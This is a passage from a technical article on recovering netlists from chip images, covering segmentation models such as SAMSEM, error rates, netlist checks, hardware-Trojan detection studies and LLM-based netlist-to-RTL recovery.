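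Training on invented layouts is also meant to protect confidentiality, since a chip's owner could share the trained network without giving away the real design. Another option is federated learning, in which several owners train a common network on their own premises and exchange only the changes to its parameters. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) applies this to a U-Net for chip images, apparently for the first time. An attacker can sometimes reconstruct training images from the exchanged changes, so Lee and colleagues suggest combining federated learning with synthetic layouts, so that only synthetic images could be recovered.

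*Towards Unsupervised SEM Image Segmentation for IC Layout Extraction* (Paar, Becker and colleagues, 2023) presents a deep-learning method that needs no manual labelling, although some of its settings still have to be adjusted for each dataset. Another technique alters labelled images of an old chip to resemble images of a new one. The old labels remain valid, so a network can learn from the altered images and then work on the new chip.

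### SAMSEM: adapting a general model

Researchers can also start with a network already trained to segment ordinary photographs. Meta's Segment Anything Model, or SAM, and its successor SAM2 outline whatever object a user points to. In 2024 Ng and colleagues adapted SAM to images of four chips and named the result SAMIC. They did not test it on other chips.

Gehrmann and colleagues built SAMSEM from SAM2 using a much more varied collection of 937 annotated images, which cover 48 metal layers of 14 chips with nodes from about 200 nm down to 20 nm. The images come from different microscopes and sample preparation methods. They used images from seven chips for training and kept the other seven chips only for testing.

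Without further training, SAM2 had an ESD error rate of 75.6 percent on the chip images. SAM2 has an image encoder that converts the picture into numerical features, a prompt encoder that processes the user's click, and a mask decoder that draws the outline. Ng and colleagues had retrained only the decoder. Doing the same in SAM2 reduced the error rate to 12.1 percent, while retraining only the image encoder reduced it to 0.8 percent. The main obstacle was therefore the features that SAM2 had learned from photographs. SAMSEM retrains all three parts, which took about 69 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor for the largest training set.

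A simple thresholding step replaces the click. It selects only the brightest areas, which are almost certainly metal, and places five random points there. SAM2 produces a mask for each point, and the software keeps the one with the highest quality score.

SAM2 works on images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, but a microscope image may be 10,000 pixels wide, and shrinking it to fit makes neighbouring wires merge. Cutting the image into patches of 512 by 512 pixels and enlarging them keeps the wires separate, but a patch may then lie entirely inside a wide wire or entirely on insulation. Without both materials to compare, the network may swap metal and background or cover the patch with false specks.

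SAMSEM therefore runs one network on the whole image and another on the patches. It then chooses between the two results for each patch by counting specks of up to 16 pixels and checking how closely the results agree. It generally takes fine wiring from the patch network and large or empty areas from the whole-image network. If both results are full of specks, it flags the patch for a person to inspect.

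**A loss that responds to connections.** The loss is a formula that measures how far the network's output is from the correct mask, and training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce it. A thin bridge barely changes an ordinary loss because it covers so few pixels. The ESD count cannot serve as the loss because it changes only in whole numbers, so it can't be used to tell which small parameter changes would help.

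SAMSEM instead adds a term called the Betti matching loss. The network's output is a probability for each pixel. The software moves a threshold through these probabilities and records when each connected piece or hole appears and when it merges with another or disappears. It does the same for the correct mask, matches the pieces and holes that lie in the same places, and penalises the differences. A bridge joins two pieces that should stay separate, so it is penalised even if it is very thin. The complete formula is

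`loss = 0.6 · cross-entropy + 0.4 · Dice loss + 0.375 · Betti matching loss`

The first two terms compare pixels. Training used only these two for the first 35 rounds and added the third once the network's output was stable.

### How well SAMSEM works

Gehrmann and colleagues compared SAMSEM with five other methods on their own images. The table gives ESD errors per hundred metal lines. FCN and DeepLabV3 are other widely used segmentation networks.

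| Method | Chips seen in training | Unseen chips |
|---|---|---|
| SAMSEM | 0.72 | 5.53 |
| U-Net | 4.44 | 44.90 |
| FCN | 5.68 | 38.38 |
| SAMIC | 5.98 | 27.16 |
| DeepLabV3 | 6.01 | 24.77 |
| Unsupervised method of Paar and colleagues | 14.69 | 22.25 |

On the chips seen in training, SAMSEM made about one sixth as many errors as U-Net, although their pixel accuracies were almost the same, at 97.2 and 96.6 percent. On the unseen chips, the unsupervised method came second. Unlike the others, it was trained on images of those chips, which was possible because it needs no labels. Its error rate was still four times that of SAMSEM.

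Tests with parts of the system removed help explain its lead over U-Net. With whole images only, the error rate on seen chips was 5.25 percent, slightly worse than U-Net's, and most of the errors were shorts. With patches only, it was 0.78 percent, so the finer scale accounts for most of the advantage on these chips. On unseen chips, the two networks had error rates of 10.60 and 9.52 percent separately and 5.53 percent together. Each network alone was far better than U-Net, probably because SAM2 had already been trained on a very wide range of images.

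The topology term contributed less. Without it, the error rate was 0.88 percent on seen chips and 5.21 percent on unseen ones, and the unseen rate was slightly lower than with the term. On unseen chips, the term reduced shorts from 234 to 170 but increased opens from 351 to 531.

More varied training data would probably help more. When Gehrmann and colleagues increased the number of training chips from one to six, errors on unseen chips kept falling without levelling off. They trained their final model on 90 percent of the images from all 14 chips, and it had an error rate of 0.62 percent on the remaining 10 percent. That figure applies only to chips the model had trained on, because no unseen chips were left for testing.

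Error rates vary widely between images, which the averages don't show. About two thirds of the patches from the seven training chips show a single layer of one chip, so the 0.72 percent error rate may largely reflect how well SAMSEM handles that layer. One image accounts for 92 of the 263 errors in this rate, because the mask used as the correct answer was slightly misaligned with the image. Without that image, the rate would be about 0.5 percent.

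The test on unseen chips used only 66 images, and a dozen of them had more than 20 errors each. In several of these, sample preparation had torn out vias or removed the inside of wires and left only their outlines, or the vias cast dark shadows that SAMSEM labelled as gaps in the wire. A better network may learn to ignore the shadows, but it cannot reliably restore metal that is missing from the sample.

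Even the best error rates leave a lot to correct. In a million metal lines, a rate of 0.72 percent means 7,200 errors and 5.53 percent means 55,300, each of which can put a wrong connection into the netlist. Software can catch some of them, for example by looking for wires that are narrower or closer together than the design rules allow. Gehrmann and colleagues accept that people will have to correct the rest and consider the workload tolerable.

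Speed is a smaller problem. SAMSEM takes 0.92 seconds per patch on an H100. A square centimetre imaged with 10 nm pixels contains at least 3.8 million patches, so one layer would take one H100 about 40 days. The patches are independent, so a hundred H100s could finish in under half a day.

The newest chips in the collection are from the 20 nm node, so SAMSEM's results don't cover images like those of the 10 nm chip that DiBattista and colleagues delayered, where brightness varied along each wire.

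### Vias

SAMSEM outlines only wires, on the grounds that thresholding or machine learning can already detect vias reliably. A via is easier to find than a wire because it is a compact spot of roughly known size. On images from industrial work, *A Data Driven Approach for Automated Integrated Circuit Segmentation* (2022) reports an F1 score of 99.05 percent for via detection. F1 combines the share of real vias that the program finds with the share of its detections that are correct. If the two shares are equal, the program misses about 9,500 vias in every million and reports about as many that don't exist. An inspector therefore has to account for these errors as well as those in the wires.

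### Recognising gates

Researchers have tested gate recognition on a much narrower range of chips. In a 2020 study cited by Zhu and colleagues, Lin and colleagues used Faster R-CNN, a network that draws a labelled box around each object it finds, to locate and identify standard cells with an average precision of 97.83 percent. However, such networks need many labelled examples and usually work only for the cell library they were trained on.

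High scores can also come from an easy test. *Supervised Feature Extraction and Synthesis of Integrated Circuits* reports 99 percent accuracy for a program that classifies cells, and explains that the few available images were so alike that the network could easily learn to tell the cell types apart.

If no library is available, software can outline the transistors and their connections and work out each gate from those, much as one can identify a NAND gate from a list of its four transistors. The outlines must be accurate on the lowest layers, where debris and noise cause the most trouble. *DEEP-LENS* (Maitra, Chakraborty and Mukhopadhyay, 2026) produces them with a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a clean drawing of the layout remains. It generates ten drawings for each microscope image and averages them.

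The chip was a microprocessor from an internet-connected device. DEEP-LENS reached an IoU of 0.908, only slightly better than the 0.898 of an earlier method that linked two U-Nets. General models did badly without retraining, as SAM2 had on metal. Three versions of SAM scored between 0.43 and 0.50. Classical edge filters scored close to zero, partly because they mark outlines while IoU compares filled areas.

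Maitra and colleagues also altered the reference drawings to imitate tampering. Their method detected about 91 percent of the shapes that were only on the chip and about 97 percent of those that were only in the drawing.

The training and test images all came from the same area of about 156 by 156 micrometres, less than 0.2 percent of the die. The cells are 700 to 800 nm wide. Maitra and colleagues expect the method to work on 16, 7 and even 2 nm chips, but have not tested it on them. They also do not report how many gates were wrongly identified, so their result cannot be compared directly with SAMSEM's error rates.

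Newer transistors make the images harder to interpret. In a fin-shaped transistor, the gate crosses over the fins. *Sub-Riemannian Snakes on the Projective Line Bundle with Applications to Segmentation* (Vis, Pisarenco and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual method of grouping connected pixels cannot separate such overlapping parts correctly.

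## Assembling the netlist and the effect of errors

Segmentation produces a separate drawing of each layer that outlines the wires, vias, polysilicon and doped silicon. Software converts these outlines into polygons, often in GDSII, the file format designers use to send layouts to the factory. It must then determine which polygons connect electrically and which logic gates the transistors form.

### Merging wires and vias into nets

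A net is a group of connected conductors, which therefore share one voltage. To find the nets, the software first gives every polygon its own number. Wherever a via overlaps one wire below it and another above it, the software gives all three the same number, along with any polygons already merged with them. After the software has processed every via, each group of polygons with the same number is one net.

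A short connection between two gates might start at an output in metal 1, go up through metal 2 to metal 3, cross part of the die, and return through metal 2 to metal 1, using five wires and four vias. A clock net, which synchronizes the storage elements, can connect to thousands of cells.

If template matching has identified the cells, the positions of their inputs and outputs are known, and the software only has to look up which net touches each one. If the manufacturing technology rules out recognising whole cells by their pattern, the software must instead start from a list of transistors and group them into gates, as *CRESS* explains.

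### One gate from polygons to text

The two-input NAND gate is small enough to follow through every step. Two polysilicon lines, A and B, cross its upper strip of p-type transistors and its lower strip of n-type ones. The software cuts each strip where the polysilicon crosses it, because the silicon under a crossing is the switch itself. This leaves three pieces of the upper strip, P1 to P3 from left to right, and three pieces of the lower one, N1 to N3. Merging everything that touches gives six nets:

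| Polygons that touch | Net |
|---|---|
| Supply rail, P1, P3 | supply |
| P2, N1, the metal of the output | n45 |
| N2 | x1 |
| N3, ground rail | ground |
| Polysilicon line A and the wire that reaches it | n12 |
| Polysilicon line B and the wire that reaches it | n31 |

Each crossing is a transistor that joins the pieces on either side of it. The software can now write down the type of each transistor, the net that switches it and the two nets it connects:

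```
p   n12   supply   n45
p   n31   n45      supply
n   n12   n45      x1
n   n31   x1       ground
```

Next, the software groups transistors whose current paths meet at a net other than supply or ground. Three of the four transistors meet at n45, and x1 links the fourth to one of them, so all four belong to one gate. The group has the same connections as the NAND gate in the library, so the software replaces the four lines with `nand2 U7 (.A(n12), .B(n31), .Y(n45));`, and the internal net x1 disappears.

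The result depends on telling the two types of transistor apart. If the software swapped the p-type and n-type strips, and the supply and ground rails, it would read the same shapes as a NOR gate, whose output is high only when both inputs are low.

### Matching groups of transistors to known gates

The comparison with the library usually uses subgraph matching, a search for copies of a small network inside a large one. Each transistor and each net is a point in the network, and each link shows which terminal of a transistor connects to which net. The library contains a small network for every known gate.

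A typical program labels each point by features such as transistor type and number of links. It picks a point in the library gate and finds the points with the same label in the chip's network. From each candidate it extends the match one link at a time, dropping any candidate that stops matching. When every part of the library gate has a counterpart, the program replaces the matched transistors with the gate.

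This search becomes slow on large circuits. *IC Reverse Engineering Netlist Extraction* (Asadi, 2021) describes a quicker method. The program computes a descriptor from how a group's transistors connect and looks it up in a database. If the descriptor isn't there, an analyst examines the group.

Some functions are identified only in a second pass. At the chip maker Tekmos, the first netlist contains inverters, NAND and NOR gates and a few more complex gates, but no storage elements. Tekmos' *Reverse Engineering Netlist Extraction* describes a further search for patterns of gates. For example, a NAND gate that drives only an OR-AND-Invert gate is combined with it into an exclusive-or (strictly an exclusive-nor, if the two gates share both inputs).

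### What segmentation errors do to the netlist

An open divides a net in two, which can disconnect a gate's input from the output that should drive it. A short merges two nets and everything already joined to either of them, so a bridge a few pixels wide can combine hundreds of connections into one net. A missed via has the same effect as an open, and a falsely detected one can act as a short.

The error rates of Gehrmann and colleagues, which count errors per metal line and leave out vias, give an idea of how many such faults to expect. Their final SAMSEM model made 119 errors in 19,088 lines, or 0.62 percent, on chips it had seen in training. The version they tested on unseen chips made 838 errors in 15,153 lines, or 5.53 percent. At those rates, circuits of different sizes would contain these numbers of faults:

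| Metal lines | Faults at 0.62% | Faults at 5.53% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 55 |
| 1 million | 6,200 | 55,300 |
| 1 billion | 6.2 million | 55.3 million |

The netlist of a chip with a billion wires would have fewer than one expected fault only if the error rate were below one in a billion. The better of the two rates is about six million times that limit. Even at one in a billion, the chance of a netlist with no faults would be only about 37 percent. To raise that chance to 99 percent, the rate would have to fall to one in a hundred billion.

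These figures are rough, partly because each "line" counted is a piece of metal on one layer, as it appears in one image, rather than a complete connection. The test images of chips seen in training contain 36,413 lines when left whole but 89,063 when cut into patches, because a wire that crosses several patches counts once in each. A long wire on a real die likewise crosses many images, and an error in tracing it can occur in any of them.

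All the wires and vias in a connection must also be correct. At an error rate of 0.62 percent per line, about 3 percent of connections with five wires would contain a fault. If each connection also has four vias and the program misses 1 percent of vias, roughly what the F1 score for via detection suggests, about 7 percent of connections would be faulty. At the error rate for unseen chips, the share is about 28 percent. This calculation treats errors as independent, but in practice they cluster where the sample is damaged or dirty, so fewer connections would fail but some areas would be unreadable.

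Other errors do little harm. In 41 of its 119 errors, the final model detected a wire that doesn't exist. If such a wire touches no via and no other wire, it connects nothing and software can delete it. The other 78 errors were opens, shorts and missed wires. They affected 0.41 percent of the lines, which would still be about four million errors in a billion lines.

Karadağ and colleagues find that almost all methods for working out what a circuit does assume a netlist without errors, so most would not work on one that has them. For instance, a program may use a formal proof to confirm that a group of gates is a multiplier. One wrong connection usually makes the proof fail, even though the rest of the multiplier is correct.

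### Checks on shapes and connections

Torrance and James's *The State-of-the-Art in IC Reverse Engineering* describes two rounds of automatic checks at the chip-analysis firm Chipworks. The first searches the layout for design-rule violations, wires that end without connecting to anything, and vias that meet no wire.

The second round of checks is run on the netlist and doesn't require knowing what the circuit is for. Every input needs something to drive it, and two ordinary outputs should not drive the same net. The checks therefore search for floating inputs, shorted outputs, nets with no inputs or outputs, and shorts between the supplies. Chipworks' software links the netlist, the circuit diagram and the marked-up images, so a correction to one changes the other two. *CAPTIVE* (2021) lists electrical error checking among the functions of Pix2Net, another commercial extraction program.

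Opens are often easy to find. Tekmos reports that most of its errors are opens caused by faulty images, and that standard netlist-checking tools locate them. An engineer then goes back to the original data to see where the broken wire should lead. If one output drives nothing and one nearby input floats, the repair is obvious. But if a scratch has cut ten wires, there are more than 3.6 million ways to pair the loose ends, and only the geometry or another sample can show which pairing is right.

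Shorts are harder to locate because two outputs on one net indicate a bridge but not its position, and the two nets may run side by side over several layers. Checking for multiple outputs also produces false alarms, since some circuits let several outputs share a wire and take turns driving it.

The worst errors leave a circuit that is electrically plausible. If stitching slips by one wire, each wire in the overlap is joined to the continuation of its neighbour. Except at the edges of the bundle, every net may still have one driver and every input a source, so checks for these properties would miss the error. They also cannot detect a NAND gate mistaken for a NOR gate, because both have the same number of inputs and outputs. If the checks found and fixed 99.9 percent of the 6.2 million faults in the table, the 6,200 hardest to detect would remain.

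### More samples and human review

A second chip of the same design can show what dust or polishing hid on the first. If errors occurred at random, a majority vote among three samples would cut an error rate of 0.62 percent to about 0.012 percent. That would still leave about 115,000 errors in a billion lines, and reducing the expected number below one would take eleven samples.

Errors are not entirely random, however. Copies of a chip have the same layout, so a network that misreads closely spaced wires on one copy is likely to misread them on the next. Voting across copies therefore removes errors caused by dust and local damage much better than errors the network repeats. Using different preparation methods, microscopes or recognition programs would make the results more independent.

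Voting also depends on all the samples containing the same circuit. If someone has altered only one of them, its extra or missing connection looks like a recognition error, and the vote discards the difference. The resulting netlist can be reliable for the design but omit a change to a particular chip. To find such a change, an inspector would have to check each disagreement on the images instead of accepting the majority.

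Karadağ and colleagues propose programs that attach a confidence score to each result and ask for a manual review where the score is low. SAM2, the general model SAMSEM is built on, can already give a probability for each pixel, which a program could use to rank doubtful places. But a network can assign a high probability to a wrong result. SAMSEM flags a patch only when both of its results are full of specks, and it treats two results as agreeing if 60 percent of their pixels match, so a clean-looking false bridge passes both tests.

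At each flagged place, a reviewer has to look at the original image, follow the wire and decide. At one minute per fault, 6,200 faults would take about 100 hours and 55,300 about 920 hours. For a billion lines at the lower rate, one person would need roughly 50 years. These estimates assume that software has already found every fault and that the image contains enough information to settle each one. Where preparation has removed the metal, a reviewer can only guess or turn to another sample.

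An analyst who knows the circuit's purpose can also check the netlist against it. For example, a block that should encrypt data has to behave like a cipher, and the analyst can test this by simulating the block or comparing it with the working chip. This kind of check was important in one of the first published recoveries.

### Published recoveries

In 2008, Nohl, Evans and colleagues recovered the cipher of the Mifare Classic, a contactless chip used in transport tickets such as London's Oyster card (*Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag*). The manufacturer had kept the cipher secret for 14 years and sold more than a billion of the chips. The die measures about one square millimetre and has six layers. The team polished it down layer by layer and photographed each layer through an ordinary light microscope.

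The chip contains several thousand gates but only about 70 types. The team marked an example of each type and worked out its function by hand. Template matching then found the other copies in under ten minutes. The matching began with the largest gates because these sometimes contain smaller ones that would otherwise match first.

They recovered only the cryptographic part of the netlist, which amounts to about 400 NAND gates. They expected the cipher to have a register of at least 48 bits and a number of exclusive-or gates, and found such a group in one corner of the chip. Tracing its connections by hand took considerable effort and produced errors. They found these errors by repeating the work and by testing for statistical properties that a cipher should have, such as parts of the circuit outputting ones and zeros equally often.

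The control logic was still missing, so the team worked out the order of the cipher's inputs by exchanging messages with a card reader. The pattern of altered keys and card numbers that the card accepted also revealed the register's structure, which matched the one they had traced on the chip. This is strong evidence that the recovered cipher was right, though the check covers only a small block. Scripts that the team wrote later found more than 95 percent of the metal connections, and four hundred gates are few enough for people to correct the rest.

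Later projects automated more of the work and moved to smaller features. *Large-Area Automated Layout Extraction Methodology for Full-IC Reverse Engineering* (2018), by Quijada, Dura and colleagues, presents a process for whole chips, from delayering to a GDSII file from which other software can extract the netlist. *Integrated flow for reverse engineering of nanoscale technologies* (2019), by Lippmann, Werner and colleagues, addresses chips at 45 nm and below and was the first work to measure the error between an extracted layout and the designer's own layout. From the extracted layout, the team derived the circuit of an elliptic-curve encryption block and divided it into smaller parts. *Verification of physical designs using an integrated reverse engineering flow* (2020) develops this into a method for checking a manufactured chip against its design.

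A German project called RESEC continued this line of work, aiming for a complete recovery process for chips at 40 nm and below (Lippmann, Baehr and colleagues, 2025). In an interim paper, Lippmann, Bette and colleagues relate the effort and yield of each stage to its value for security, using a design with experimental hardware Trojans. The work covers the full sequence from chip to circuit, but the circuit demonstrated in 2019 and 2020 was an encryption block, far smaller than a modern processor.

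All of this still involves manual work. Degate, an early open-source program, recognises gates, vias and wires, but *CAPTIVE* notes that the user then has to build the netlist by hand. Karadağ and colleagues consider fully automatic recognition unrealistic and manual correction unavoidable. For the first claim they cite two studies from 2018 and 2020, before anyone had adapted large general models such as SAM2 to chip images. SAMSEM has since reduced the amount of correction, but it still makes enough errors to need some.

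### The gap between published research and practice

The March 2026 survey by Karadağ and colleagues found that most research covers older chips, made at nodes from 180 to 28 nm. Only four papers cover fin-shaped transistors, and none cover gate-all-around ones. Of the survey's 187 papers, 87 deal with recovering circuits from manufactured chips, 23 with programmable chips, whose circuits an analyst can recover from a configuration file, and 77 with analyzing netlists. The finding about nodes is based on only 40 of the 87 papers on manufactured chips, and another 39 of them don't state the node.

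The survey also tested how far others can build on this research. Only 31 of the 187 papers publicly released software, images or other material, and two of them shared a release, leaving 30 releases. Five of these were no longer accessible or were not provided on request. Two research assistants spent at least six hours on each release before giving up on it. All 20 available programs ran, but only six ran without problems. The team reproduced key results for seven releases across all three fields.

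Most of the failures came from missing images, netlists, labels or scoring tools. Outsiders therefore cannot check most of the published claims, though the failures don't show that the original results were wrong. Only 10 percent of papers with defence funding or affiliations and 7 percent of those with industry affiliations released material, compared with 19 percent of the rest.

Firms that sell chip analysis have long worked on newer chips than most academic papers cover. In 2009, when chip makers were still moving to the 45 nm node, Torrance and James reported that Chipworks was already extracting circuits from 45 nm chips with up to 12 metal layers. With government funding, DiBattista and colleagues have since delayered entire 10 nm chips. The survey considered only peer-reviewed papers, not technical reports, so its figures are a poor guide to what companies and intelligence agencies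 can do.

The 10 nm work still provides no netlist, and any fuller private results are hard for others to evaluate. Karadağ and colleagues point out that even a government agency cannot independently verify its contractors' results if the tools and data are proprietary. This problem would be harder for two states inspecting each other's chips, since each would have to accept a netlist that the other's analysts had corrected by hand.

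## Checking a recovered chip with and without a reference design

An inspector who has a trusted reference design, either the layout file or the intended netlist, only has to check whether the chip differs from it. Without one, the inspector has to work out what thousands or millions of unnamed gates do. Researchers have compared whole small chips with their layouts and found almost every planted change. Since 2025, language models have made software much better at interpreting unfamiliar netlists, but the published successes involve small circuits and netlists free of imaging errors.

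### Comparing a chip with its design

One kind of comparison aligns the images with the layout and then checks each shape or cell at its expected position. Shapes in the images never match the layout exactly, because corners come out rounded, widths vary and the microscope adds noise. The software has to allow for this normal variation, or it would report false differences all over the die.

The other kind of check compares the recovered netlist with the intended one and ignores geometry. Matching software starts from points that both netlists share, such as the chip's external connections, and works inwards. If a net that has already been matched drives exactly one NAND gate in each netlist, those two gates correspond, and so do their outputs. Where the software can't match the two netlists, it reports a difference.

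An equivalence checker compares behaviour instead, by trying to prove that both circuits produce the same outputs for every possible input. If they don't, it returns a counterexample, an input for which the outputs differ. The circuits can pass this check despite harmless differences in structure, but they can also pass when one has added gates that never affect an output. An inspector looking for Trojans therefore needs the structural match as well.

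Comparing a chip with a reference design tolerates more image error than recovering its full netlist. To recover a netlist, software has to identify each feature from all the possibilities. In a comparison, it only has to decide whether the image is consistent with the design. A blurred cell may be impossible to identify among a hundred types but still look enough like a NAND gate to match a layout that has one there.

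Mistakes also do less harm when the chip is compared with a reference design. Without a reference, a recognition error changes the recovered circuit and may go unnoticed if the result is electrically plausible. In a comparison, the error shows up as a disagreement at a known position, where an analyst can check the image and dismiss it. This is true even when the image mosaic is misaligned by one wire, an error that ordinary electrical checks can miss.

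This tolerance is limited, because an image too poor to tell two cells apart matches the layout whichever of them is on the chip. A stricter program then raises more false alarms, and a more lenient one misses more changes.

### The red-team study

Puschner and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake on four chips, made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm. Thorben Moos, a team member, had designed the chips during his doctoral research, so the team had both the design files and the finished chips. Nobody could alter the finished chips, so Moos altered the design files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The rest of the team searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

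Moos, as the red team, changed ten cells at random positions in each chip's design file, so 40 of about 3.4 million cells differed between the files and the chips. Four of the ten changes simulated an added cell. In these places the file had a filler cell, which only occupies empty space in a row, where the chip had a logic cell. The other six simulated a replaced cell, so the file had a different type of logic cell from the chip.

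The blue team imaged the cells from the back. Its software read the position, outline and label of every cell from the layout file and converted the positions into image coordinates. It then cut each cell out of the mosaic and applied one of two tests:

- **Added cells.** Logic cells contain vias and filler cells don't. The program looked for bright spots of the right size and contrast wherever the layout showed a filler cell.
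- **Replaced cells.** The program took an image of one cell of each type as a template and compared it with every other cell that had the same label. For types that look alike, it compared only the positions of the vias.

The templates came from the chip's own images, so rounded corners and similar effects appeared in both pictures and mostly cancelled out. The method used no machine learning.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
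|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Computing time (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. The 517 false alarms amount to 0.015 percent of the cells, and dust and debris caused about a third of them. On the 28 nm chip, a speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells. The 90 nm chip produced far more false alarms than the 65 and 40 nm chips, so the number of false alarms depends on more than the node.

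At one minute each, a reviewer could look at all 367 flagged cells on the 28 nm chip in about six hours. But that chip is tiny, and a square centimetre with the same density of false alarms would have about 37,000.

The detection rate at 28 nm is very uncertain, because finding three of six replacements is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 12 and 88 percent. Random changes are also a poor model of an attacker, who would choose the least visible ones. But a working Trojan may need several altered cells, and an inspector who finds any one of them can reject the chip. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, March 2026) reported finding all the planted changes in the same images, but also that such inspection can miss other changes.

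The study covered only the layer with the cells, so it could not have detected a change to the wiring alone. Puschner and colleagues also assume that the original design is benign. A backdoor added by the designer would match the layout. This is a serious weakness if the layout file comes from the party under inspection, because the inspector then has to check the design as well as the chip.

### Doping, which ordinary images may not show

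Dopants, the atoms added to make silicon n-type or p-type, are sparse and don't alter the chip's shapes, so two differently doped transistors can look identical. In 2013 Becker and colleagues proposed a Trojan in which a malicious factory changes only the doping to leave a gate's output stuck at 0 or 1. They assumed that visual inspection would not reveal the change.

A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, showed that an electron microscope can reveal differences in doping. They used a 180 nm test chip whose cells hide their function in the doping, a technique intended to make copying harder. The chip contained ten copies of each of ten versions of the cell. The team polished it down to the contacts between the transistors and the wiring. The versions were hardly distinguishable under a light microscope, but their contacts differed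 in brightness in the electron microscope.

Some contacts look bright and others dark because of voltage contrast, the effect that DiBattista and colleagues used on their 10 nm chip. At a suitable voltage, the beam knocks more electrons out of the surface than it delivers, which leaves a positive charge. A contact that touches a large conducting region can draw replacement electrons from it, so it stays at a low voltage and looks bright. A contact on a small, isolated region charges up and pulls some of the escaping electrons back before they reach the detector, so it looks dark.

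The size of that region depends on the doping directly under the contact and the doping of the well, the larger area of silicon around it. Each can be n-type or p-type, which gives four combinations. Current passes easily in only one direction across a boundary between the two types, so each combination supplies electrons differently. At a magnification of 1,500, only one of the four stood out. At 6,000 and above, Sugawara and colleagues could tell all four apart, as white, light grey, dark grey and black.

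Quadrupling the magnification can require up to sixteen times as many images. Sugawara and colleagues estimate that an encryption block of about 15,000 gates takes 77 images at the lower magnification, so it would need up to about 1,230 at the higher one. The inspector must also expose and image the contact layer, which isn't necessary when checking only the metal layers. For 10 nm chips, DiBattista and colleagues describe voltage contrast only for the wells, but an inspector would also have to see the doping of each transistor's terminals to reproduce the four-way test.

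### Interpreting a netlist without a reference

Without a reference design, the analyst starts with unnamed gates and tries to recover larger units. Flip-flops, which store one bit each, are a good place to start. Designers group them into registers of 8, 32 or 64 bits, but the netlist lists each flip-flop separately.

The bits of a register usually share control signals and exchange data with the same neighbouring registers. Software can therefore find registers by repeatedly splitting groups of flip-flops whose connections differ. Suppose a circuit has 24 flip-flops, eight that load data on signal e1 and sixteen on signal e2. The first split separates the eight from the sixteen. If half of the sixteen take their data from the first group and the other half from within their own group, a second split separates those halves. The program stops when it can split no further, here with three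 eight-bit registers. Karadağ and colleagues describe several other clues, including similar logic in front of each bit and physical closeness on the die, which an analyst can measure from images.

Many of the flip-flops that control the circuit belong to state machines, small circuits that keep track of which step of a procedure comes next. The next step depends on the current one, so the flip-flops' outputs feed back to their own inputs, and software can search for these loops. In real designs, however, control and data often influence each other so much that everything ends up in one large loop.

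Once the analyst has a plausible group of gates, software can compare it with a library of known blocks such as adders. An exact search for matching structure is slow and fails if the designer's tools built the same function differently, so some programs compare behaviour instead. These programs must first work out which wire carries which bit. In a four-bit adder with a carry output, the lowest bit of an input can affect all five outputs, the next bit four, the next three and the highest only two, so a program can order the input wires by counting the outputs each one affects. A solver can then try to prove that the block is an adder.

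Graph neural networks learn such patterns from examples. Each gate starts with a list of numbers that describes its type and connections. In each round, the network combines a gate's numbers with those of its neighbours, so after a few rounds the gate's numbers reflect the surrounding circuit. The network then predicts whether the gate belongs to an adder, a multiplier or some other unit. Researchers have also used such networks to divide a netlist into modules and to separate control flip-flops from data flip-flops.

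The circuits used to test these methods are often easier to analyze than real chips. Karadağ and colleagues point out that a 2022 network for classifying gates was evaluated on netlists in which the design software had not merged logic across module boundaries. Other methods have been tested only on arithmetic circuits, or start from a netlist already divided perfectly into modules. Few attempts go beyond identifying modules. In one from 2024, analysts traced simulations by hand and used a partly symbolic simulation to produce a Python program that behaves like the circuit.

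### Language models

Since 2025 researchers have also used language models to turn netlists into register-transfer-level (RTL) code, the form in which engineers usually write digital hardware. RTL code names registers and describes how they change, so a line such as `count <= count + 1` can replace dozens of gates. Gate-Breaker, a 2025 tool, gives a model the whole netlist and accepts answers that pass a simulation. But the simulation covers only the inputs in the test, and a model can easily lose track of the connections in a long list of gates.

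*Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026) presents LOCA, a method that recovers code from a netlist piece by piece. Software groups related flip-flops and collects all the gates that determine each group's next value. A separate agent rewrites each piece as compact code. A formal checker either proves that the code matches the gates or returns a counterexample, and the agent can retry twice. If it still fails, the original gates stay in place, which makes the result less readable but not wrong. Further agents combine the pieces, and the checker compares the final code with the whole netlist.

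A copy of the gates would also pass this proof, so Efe and colleagues measure how much the code condenses them:

`R = 1 − (Boolean operators in the code / Boolean operators in the netlist)`

They count a recovery as successful only if the proof holds and R is above 60 percent. LOCA succeeded at least once with 17 of 21 combinations of model and circuit, compared with 6 of 21 for models that received the whole netlist. It succeeded in 88 of 119 runs, or 74 percent. The median cost per run was below one dollar with Claude Haiku 5.5, the cheapest model. Some of the individual results were:

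| Circuit | Gates | Model | Successful runs | Median cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small controller | 111 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 10 | $0.28 |
| Same controller | 111 | GPT-6.1-sol | 3 of 3 | $1.03 |
| Serial interface | 882 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9 of 10 | $0.71 |
| Small processor | 1,648 | GPT-6.1-sol | 3 of 3 | $5.89 |
| DES cipher | 3,375 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 3 | $5.15 |
| Part of an Intel 80386, earlier version of LOCA | 20,794 | GPT-6.1-sol | 1 of 2 | $25.22 |

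The largest circuit that the final version recovered had 4,909 gates, and it recovered that circuit in one of four runs. Size alone doesn't explain the failures, since the cheapest model never recovered a controller with only 111 gates. Where the software cuts the netlist also matters, since recovery never succeeded when it made pieces of similar size without following the register groups.

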